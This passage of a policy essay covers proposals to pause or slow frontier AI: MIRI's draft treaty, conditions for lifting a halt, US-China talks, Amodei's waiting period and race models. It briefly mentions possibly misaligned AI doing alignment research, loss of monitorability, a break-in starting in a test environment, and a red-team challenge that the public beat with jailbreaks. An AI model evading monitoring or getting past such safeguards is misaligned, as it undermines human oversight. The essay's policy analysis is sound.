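Even a harmless country outside the treaty is a problem, because members have to pay to monitor it. Researchers may move there, members may hide projects there, and its companies can undercut competitors that bear the cost of the rules. MIRI acknowledges these problems and proposes incentives to join and penalties for staying out. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer members would get technical and financial help. Non-members would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and could not sell AI services to members. MIRI argues that the chip supply chain is so narrow that no outside country could make the best chips if the United States, China and their close allies all took part.

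Members would also have to stop their own people from helping outsiders. It would be illegal to fund, teach, equip or otherwise assist the banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Former AI developers would get funded positions in safer research, partly so that outsiders would have to pay more to hire them. These measures address Belrose's prediction that researchers would leave for countries that had not paused.

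If someone still tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then move to cyberattacks on the project, and then seize or disable its hardware. In extreme cases they could destroy the hardware. The same measures would apply to members that cheat. A country could leave the treaty, but over 12 months it would have to help disable its large clusters, and it would still face these measures if it then raced for superintelligence.

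MIRI compares this with the way other countries have treated North Korea and Iran. The comparison is only partly encouraging, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The world has survived several countries building bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but on MIRI's premise it would not survive one country building superintelligence. MIRI concedes that a pause without global coverage can't eliminate the risk, and that many years of research outside the coalition might cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips. It claims that partial coverage would still make an attempt to build superintelligence slower, easier to detect and more likely to fail.

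### Starting in stages, and Plan A

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all of this at once, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, developing ways to verify compliance, and adding binding commitments as political support grows. This makes the first step much easier, but it conflicts with their own warnings about delay, because chips spread and algorithms improve while governments build confidence.

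The AI Futures Project's Plan A accepts a much longer delay before pausing. Countries would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, although the group also favours pausing as soon as possible. The six-year gap between agreement and pause is the main difference from the MIRI draft, which would freeze progress near the level at which the treaty took effect. MIRI's pause would also last until its conditions are met, rather than for five years.

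A late pause would give inspectors years of practice before anyone relied on them to enforce a full stop, and would give researchers more capable models to study and to use in alignment work. People would also get more of AI's benefits in the meantime. The main weakness of a late pause is that someone has to recognise the last safe moment to stop. Scher and colleagues think nobody can do this reliably, and they doubt that AI systems could be trusted to solve alignment, since the systems capable of doing so might be misaligned. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2029 to 2035, the same compute would be 729 times as effective by the time the pause began. The plan therefore depends on how tightly the agreement restrains development before the pause.

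Scher and colleagues agree that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want a treaty that allows a halt to last decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and because leaders could always end a long halt early. Their argument is reasonable if governments could end the halt, but that is less certain than they suggest.

### How a halt could end

The MIRI draft suggests that governments lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years, experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls exist against misuse. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines conditions like these in more detail. He assumes a treaty between China and the NATO countries that caps the computation used in a training run, and imagines governments raising the cap in steps so they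 would not have to choose between a total halt and no halt.

A good condition for lifting the halt would be met when AI had become safe enough to develop, and not before. But many people would have a stake in the result. Companies would try to satisfy the wording of the condition whether or not the danger had passed, and people who opposed AI for other reasons might try to prolong the halt after the danger had passed.

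| Condition for easing the halt | How it could end the halt too soon | How it could keep the halt going too long |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Developers prepare to race on that date and lobby against renewal | Opponents of AI lobby for renewal after the danger has passed |
| Approval by a council of experts | The council is less cautious than the governments | The council is more cautious, or its members never agree |
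| A technical test of safety | A model passes the test but fails in use | The test demands a proof that nobody can produce |
| No serious AI incidents | Weak models cause no trouble, which says little about stronger ones | Someone causes an incident on purpose |
| A joint global AI project | The project exists, but alignment remains unsolved | A country whose participation is essential refuses to join |
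| No condition at all | All the parties agree to end the halt for economic reasons | One party withholds its consent |

Finke gives an example of how a safety test could mislead. In 2025, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test could have ended the halt based on an unreliable safeguard.

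Finke rates progress in safety research and in society's readiness as the most accurate sign that a halt could end, but thinks it is only moderately easy to verify. A fixed date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with whether AI is safe. His compromise is a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions. If the parties can't accept them by the end, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A country could withdraw earlier with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it, such as an outsider getting enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre has taken so far.

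This would make the treaty easier to sign, but also easier to get out of. A country that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension. It could also withdraw with all its chips in working order, which the MIRI draft is designed to prevent. But under the MIRI draft, either founding member could use its veto to keep the cap in place indefinitely. The choice depends partly on whether it is worse for a halt to be too easy or too hard to end. Anyone who accepts MIRI's premise should prefer one that is too hard to end, while someone who thinks the risk is a few per cent should worry more about being unable to end it.

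In a prolonged halt, the world would lose benefits of AI, including the cures for disease that Amodei hopes for. The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use and allows exceptions for medical AI, which would preserve some of those benefits but not the ones that need a more capable general system.

### Concentrated power and the risk of war

A treaty of this kind would give governments the power to gather chips in a few places, monitor training runs and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse all three powers, but argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries.

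The comparison is fair, but a halt and a private company racing without oversight aren't the only options. A government could regulate AI companies at home without giving Washington and Beijing a veto over everyone's research. The reply is also weaker for people in countries outside the council, who would be giving up an important technology on the word of the two countries that lead it. For them, a lot depends on whether the shared computing clusters are as accessible as MIRI promises.

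Enforcement could also start a war. Disabling a data centre in a small country would be dangerous, and disabling one in China or the United States would mean one nuclear power attacking another. MIRI answers that force would be a last resort, that members would try to limit the damage, and that inspections and the gathering of chips would discourage cheating. It also expects an uncontrolled race to create reasons for war, since a country about to fall permanently behind might strike first. This reply is strongest while both founders still want the treaty. MIRI acknowledges that the treaty could collapse if one country rushed to build superintelligence and the others, unsure that they could stop it, dropped the agreement and joined the race.

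### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They think that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that someone should have a text ready when they do. There is some public support. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. After Democrats won Congress in November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But a treaty needs the support of the American president and the Chinese leadership, who have agreed on much less.

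In September 2026, around the time of a summit in Washington, the US and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, although the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first session that month, and the two sides set the next one for 27 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel, none of which would limit either country's training runs.

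Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry says AI should remain under human control but doesn't mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same week, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

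Trump's position is unclear. Business Standard reports that he opposed "robust" regulation in Shenzhen, but VOA and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* give the word as "globalist", which would make the remark a rejection of international rules in particular. Yet he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. China seems keener on cooperation, but its foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, which doesn't fit easily with a council of two. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

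As of December 2026, the two countries have a forum and a planned incident channel, but no agreement to slow down. An optimist can say that the staged version of the MIRI treaty would begin this way, but two governments that wanted to avoid accidents while racing would take the same steps.

Some of the doubt about a treaty may be self-fulfilling. In the example above, a government that puts the risk at 20% should halt if it is more than 67% confident that its rival will keep to a halt. Suppose it is 70% confident, and then the heads of the leading AI companies tell it that no international agreement could hold. If its confidence drops to 60%, it should build instead. The rival sees this, loses confidence and builds too. The prediction prevented a halt that both would have kept. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would favour a slower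 pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Governments rely on people like them for advice, so their doubts have more influence than most.

This doesn't mean Amodei should call a halt feasible if he believes it isn't. If inspectors couldn't find a hidden training run, false confidence would lead honest countries to stop while a cheating one kept training. The charge that calling a halt infeasible helps make it so is fair when "infeasible" means the other side would never agree, because agreement depends partly on what each side expects. The charge is much weaker when "infeasible" means nobody could detect cheating, since pessimism doesn't make chips easier to hide.

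## The case for slowing down within a lead

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can slow down without their agreement and stay ahead, provided it doesn't slow down too much. On this view, the leader can use the months of its lead for safety work. It doesn't have to trust outsiders or expect them to stop, which appeals to people who think a treaty is implausible but going at full speed is reckless.

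Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the followers keep up a steady pace. The leader could stop completely for six months, or it could continue at two-thirds of the followers' speed for 18 months. In both cases the followers draw level at the end, and the leader gets there six months later than it would have at full speed. In general, a leader that is *L* months ahead and moves at a fraction *s* of the followers' speed has *L* / (1 − *s*) months before they catch up, but the total delay is never more than *L* months.

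Amodei accepts this limit. In a September 2026 passage that Zilan Qian of the Centre for the Governance of AI quotes and criticises, he warned that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. But the extra year or two he wants is at least as long as the American lead by his own estimate, and a prudent leader would not use up the whole lead. The rest of the time would have to come from an agreement with China, or from followers who slow down when the leader does.

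### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan, published that September, has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies, and global coordination. They need not happen in that order. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access. They would check whether a company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He says they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but a company that agrees to hold back needs a way to know that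 its rivals are doing the same.

Coordination among democracies would give companies more room to slow down. If the American companies agreed on common safety standards and a limit on the rate of progress, they could use their lead over China to slow down, not just the few months that separate them from one another. But competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. Altman replied that companies could start coordinating without new laws or an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

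Amodei divides global coordination into four levels, from the most feasible to the least. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the first three, and TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* mentions the last:

1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Tests for cyber and biological risks before a model's release, perhaps through a global standards body.
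3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. A global agreement on the pace of frontier development, possibly with a pause, which Amodei calls "unlikely".

Only the last two would give the leader more time. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may make AI much safer. This is plausible if both countries slow down by the same amount. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing began in September has so far produced none of the four.

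### The waiting period

In November Anthropic CEO Amodei explained how a speed limit on AI could work. Each new model already seems to speed up work on the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

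Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that a government agency could extend the period considerably, with narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that prevent a runaway reaction in a nuclear reactor.

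This would slow self-improvement. Suppose, for example, that model 1 needs eight months of research to produce model 2, and that each model does such research twice as fast as the one before. Older models keep working during each wait. The table gives the month each model would arrive.

| Waiting period | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 15.5 |
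| Half a month | 8 | 12.25 | 14.5 | 15.75 | 16.5 |
| Two months | 8 | 13 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| Three months | 8 | 13.5 | 17 | 19 | 20.5 |

Without a wait, the gaps between models shrink towards zero and every later model arrives before month 16. Any wait prevents this, but a short one adds little time. A half-month wait delays model 6 by one month, while a three-month wait delays it by five. The three-month wait delays model 3 by only six weeks, because waiting has little effect until AI is doing the research quickly. Most of the delay therefore comes when self-improvement is fastest, which suits a leader that can slow down by only a few months.

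In practice, training time and chip supply would slow the process even without a rule, so the example exaggerates both the runaway and the benefit of preventing it. Waiting also gives people time to study a new model before it helps build its successor, a benefit the table leaves out.

The Business Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic's own 14-day wait covers only models that advance the frontier and exempts work on safety, alignment and security. Amodei says the wait may get longer, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

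The exemption is sensible but hard to police, because a model that is good at safety research is probably good at other AI research too. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes a test in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers had five to seven days to propose and test ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. Research on making a model follow instructions reliably is safety work, but it also makes the model more useful. A company in a hurry should not be the only judge of which projects qualify.

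### What Anthropic's delay stopped

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it beyond January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back the full internal deployment of one of them.

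Smaller research projects continued. According to UA.News, Amodei admits in a note that these will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. The next model should therefore be delayed by less than six weeks, unless Anthropic extends the delay.

The company used the time to move dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It began training sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These changes may matter more than the new date, because an embedded evaluator can check who works on what and whether a flaw still exists.

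Amodei called the delay "very substantial", which is a fair description of what Anthropic gave up, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But the frontier as a whole may not have slowed by six weeks. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report hostile to Amodei.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

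A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, while Amodei's waiting period would limit how fast it improves. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

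Altman and Brockman also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main test would be monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. They still consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and want many companies to compete. But they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and they think every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

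These limits are harder to fit within a lead than a waiting period, which ends on a known date. A company that can't meet a threshold's conditions might have to wait for years, and a rival that ignored the threshold would overtake it. Altman and Brockman acknowledge the problem, saying that OpenAI's pause in September had a "real competitive cost" and that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They propose that all developers share the same standards. But as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei would have government agencies and licensed auditors check compliance and enforce the rules.

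They also don't say what OpenAI would do if China kept going. In September Altman had written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which leaves open how much Chinese pressure would justify it. In a post accompanying the November statement, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

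### What each kind of slowdown slows

Developers can slow down in several ways, and each leaves some kind of progress untouched.

| Form of slowdown | What it slows | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute for capability work | Large training runs and experiments | Better algorithms, which get more from the same compute |
| Waiting period | The use of new models to build their successors | Research by people and older models |
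| Delayed pretraining | The next generation of models | Small experiments and improvements to existing models |
| Capability threshold | Work beyond the threshold, until safeguards are ready | Everything below the threshold |
| Delayed release | Access for customers, criminals and rivals | Everything inside the company |

Amodei considers two ways the law could slow the frontier, caps on compute and capability thresholds set by a government agency, and he prefers the thresholds. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but if algorithms improve as quickly as MIRI estimates, regulators would have to cut a compute cap by two-thirds every year just to hold capability steady.

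Delaying releases does the least to prevent loss of control. It can prevent misuse and make a model harder to copy, but it would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test environment. For someone mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, a waiting period is a better use of a small lead, because it targets the process that could accelerate out of control and leaves most other work unaffected. Someone more worried about criminals using AI could reasonably prefer to delay releases.

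A company can also slow down in one way while speeding up in another. In early November, the Washington Post observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite their calls to slow down, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The criticism was fair, but stopping releases would not have fully answered it, because research inside the companies could have continued at full speed.

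### Measuring a speed limit

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Enforcing such a limit would require an agreed unit of capability, which doesn't yet exist.

OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). Lower is better, and a perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", and OpenAI has promised to publish its figures.

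Perplexity depends on how a developer splits up the text. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. If one model treats the word as a single piece, that model's perplexity is 16. If the other splits it into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although it is no better at predicting the word. Pachocki admits that figures from different companies are hard to compare, and that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Amodei still welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

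A waiting period avoids much of this trouble, since anyone with access to a company's records can check how long it waited. But someone must still decide which models are capable enough to trigger the wait and when training has finished. A company that improved its model in many small steps could argue that no single step was significant. Regulators could respond by comparing each version with the last one that had completed a wait, so that small improvements add up.

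These decisions would give the regulator a lot of power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also fears that the biggest companies would write the rules to keep newcomers out. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would exempt most newcomers at first, but not one about to catch up with the leaders.

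### How far ahead is enough

Even with a good measure of its lead, a government might never think the lead was large enough to let it slow down. Qian spoke to people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down. None had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead would be enough. She infers from the policies they support that their answer is "the larger, the better". Chinese models have trailed American ones in evaluations throughout the past year, yet Americans keep hearing that China is about to win. When Chinese models look comfortably behind, people point to China's engineers, power stations or data instead.

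Qian asks whether any of these would let China overtake during a slowdown, and concludes that they matter little.

- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry accounts for almost two-thirds of its consumption, and extra power can't replace missing chips.
- **Talent.** Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
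- **Data.** Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries start from much the same, mostly Western, text.

She thinks the fear persists because people mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. Unless someone addresses that fear, she expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against slowing down.

Qian's account of Washington rests on a few conversations, but some of the worry is reasonable. A government that overestimates its lead may discover the mistake too late. It can guard against this by holding some months of the lead in reserve, enough to notice that a rival has sped up and to return to full speed. If noticing takes two months and restarting takes one, a country that is nine months ahead can give up six. Officials could disagree about each number and still make a decision. If they refuse to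 estimate any, they will never consider a lead large enough to slow down, as Qian predicts.

### Slowing down while widening the gap

Amodei wants the democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" to give them room to pace themselves. They could do this by holding China back or by moving faster themselves, but moving faster partly defeats the purpose. If American companies race to gain three months and then use them to proceed cautiously, they reach the dangerous systems no later than if they had never raced. They may have better models to study while they wait, which Amodei sees as a real benefit. But the plan works only if they stop racing and wait, and the people Qian met could not say when they would.

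Export controls and measures against distillation avoid this problem, because they add to the lead without speeding up American development. But they may prevent the treaty the United States would need for a longer slowdown. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. That requires the United States to be willing to lift its restrictions in exchange for Chinese restraint, which will be hard for a government that regards the largest possible lead as a goal in itself.

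### Whether the United States could pace alone

The budget of months assumes that followers keep their speed when the leader slows down. *America First*, a blog post that appeared soon after the AI employees' letter of July 2026, questions this assumption. American officials and companies often claim that Chinese developers progress by copying American models. If so, the post argues, Chinese developers may be able to keep up but not overtake, and slowing American progress might slow everyone, even without a treaty.

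This would make Amodei's limit too strict. If followers progress at only a fraction *q* of their usual speed with nobody ahead of them, they need *L* / *q* months to reach the leader's present level. A six-month lead would last a year if their speed halved. The post's author admits the idea is speculative, notes that Chinese developers have also invented techniques that American companies now use, and wants someone to measure how much each new foreign model depends on publicly available American ones.

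Even if the United States could slow down without an agreement with China, all the leading American companies would still have to slow down together, which would require a domestic law or pact.

The post also suggests that American companies could preserve their lead by slowing the release of new capabilities more than their internal work. That might work against competitors, but it would do little about recursive self-improvement, and the public would know less about what the companies had built. To get the safety benefit, they would have to slow their internal research as well. How long they could keep this up without losing their lead would depend on how much progress followers can make without new American models to copy.

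## Why developers keep going when most would rather slow down

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all spoke in favour of a slower pace, but their companies kept building. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) assumes the executives meant what they said. It points out that each company can slow its own work but not the others', so all of them may move faster than any of them thinks wise.

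Game theory can explain why developers keep going when most would rather slow down, even if none of them are foolish or insincere. It also suggests that the outcome depends mostly on how large the shared danger is compared with the prize for winning.

### A two-player example

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend a lot and neither gets far ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the one that pauses gets 0.

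Racing is better for each developer whatever the other does. It yields 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

These payoffs leave out the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that whenever any developer races, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe in which every developer loses *L*, even those that paused. Every payoff then falls by the expected loss, *pL*, except the payoff when all developers pause.

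| A developer's choice | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 − *pL* |
| Race | 4 − *pL* | 1 − *pL* |

Once *pL* exceeds 1, racing alone yields less than 3, so neither developer wants to break a mutual pause. But if one races, the other still does better by racing too, since it bears the expected loss either way and gets 1 instead of 0 before that loss. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who chase hares if they doubt each other.

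The outcome depends on how much the developers trust each other. As with a halt between two countries, the more each side has to lose, the less confident it needs to be that the other will pause. Here, pausing is the better choice if the chance that the other pauses is greater than 1/*pL*.

If one developer is certain to race, it makes sense for another to pause only if a second racer would raise the expected loss by more than 1. For example, if the loss is 2 with one racer and 4 with two, pausing alone yields −2 and joining the race yields −3. A second racer might add that much danger if competition made both developers less careful. It would add almost nothing if the first racer was going to build the same dangerous system at about the same time anyway, which is what people usually mean when they say that others will continue.

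In an intermediate case, one racer creates an expected loss of only 0.5, but two create a loss of 2. Each developer would then like to race alone, but would rather pause than join a rival that is already racing. If one pauses and the other exploits this by racing, neither has a reason to switch.

If a fine or lawsuit takes more than 1 from the payoff of a developer that races, and nothing from one that pauses, pausing is the better choice whatever the other developer does, even with no risk of catastrophe. A law could therefore end a race between companies in one country without requiring them to trust each other.

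### How bad a catastrophe is compared with winning

The example treats *pL* as given, but people disagree about it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay by a philosophy teacher, works out how likely a catastrophe has to be before a mutual pause becomes stable. If winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe has probability *p* and does harm *D*, and the status quo is worth 0, then racing alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is negative once *p* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, 10% if it would be nine times as bad, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad.

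Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. The essay concludes that even by the company heads' own estimates, a mutual pause could be stable. The level of risk at which a pause becomes stable doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses while both sides pause. But the fear of losing matters a great deal in practice, because it raises how confident each side must be that the other will stop before it stops too.

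A commenter on the essay reasonably objects that superintelligence could let an individual live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, so someone in power might value winning about as much as they fear a catastrophe. That would raise the threshold back to 50%.

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, have used both framings. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) uses the more pessimistic one in its title. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

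If the race is a stag hunt, a mistake about the other side's intentions can start a race that neither side wanted. Such mistakes are likely with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. The paper also argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, an American sprint could push China into racing.

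### Cutting corners to win

In the two-player example, the chance of catastrophe doesn't depend on how hard the developers compete. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which it does. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

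A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases: nobody knows any team's skill, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows every team's skill. In the first case, each team chooses a safety level of *μ* / (*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or full safety if that is more than 1. The table applies their formulas to teams with maximum enmity and *μ* = 2, so skill can count for up to twice as much as skipping safety.

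| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely as more teams compete, because each has less chance of winning if it is careful. More surprisingly, disaster also becomes more likely when teams know how skilled they and their rivals are. How careful the leader can be then depends on its lead over the second-place team, and a close race leaves little room for caution. A team that knows nothing about anyone's skill has less reason to take a desperate risk.

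Contrary to the usual pattern, adding teams lowers the risk when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. At *μ* = 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win when there are five.

Teams in the model cannot choose to stop, and a disaster is never worse for them than losing to a hated rival. Someone who thinks a disaster would kill everyone should therefore expect more caution than the model predicts. But its result about the number of teams has held up in a different kind of model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the firms towards speed. They also find that once the market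 is large enough, firms race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them.

### A leader and a follower

Armstrong's teams can only be more or less careful. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give two countries a choice between racing and pausing, and allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Their model has four parameters:

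- the capability gap, meaning how far the leader is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of winning safely;
- technological uncertainty, which makes the better-placed country less certain to win.

A country that races gains speed but runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses runs no risk. Depending on the parameters, the two countries end up in one of four situations.

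| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because a catastrophe would cost more than racing could gain |
| Trust | Both pause if they trust each other, and both race if they don't |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, but the follower races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the boundaries between racing and pausing when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). If the countries are level, they race whenever the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the outcome depends on trust, and above 8.9 both pause. If uncertainty doubles, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

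The pattern changes if one country has a lead, say one large enough to give it an 88% chance of winning when both race or both pause. If the harm from a catastrophe would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of winning, the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing. Above 3.6, both pause. This is a problem for anyone who wants the leader to slow down within its lead, because the same level of danger may give the leader good reason to be careful and the follower good reason to race.

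In this model, however, when both countries pause, one of them still wins the race, with no risk. So "pausing" means careful development that always works, and the model doesn't include the option of agreeing never to build superintelligence. If a pause only reduced the danger, or if nobody learned how to build the technology safely, the boundaries would move. The model gives more support to a temporary pause that solves the safety problem than to an indefinite ban.

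The 15% is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those researchers were not estimating how the risk differs between a country that races and one that pauses.

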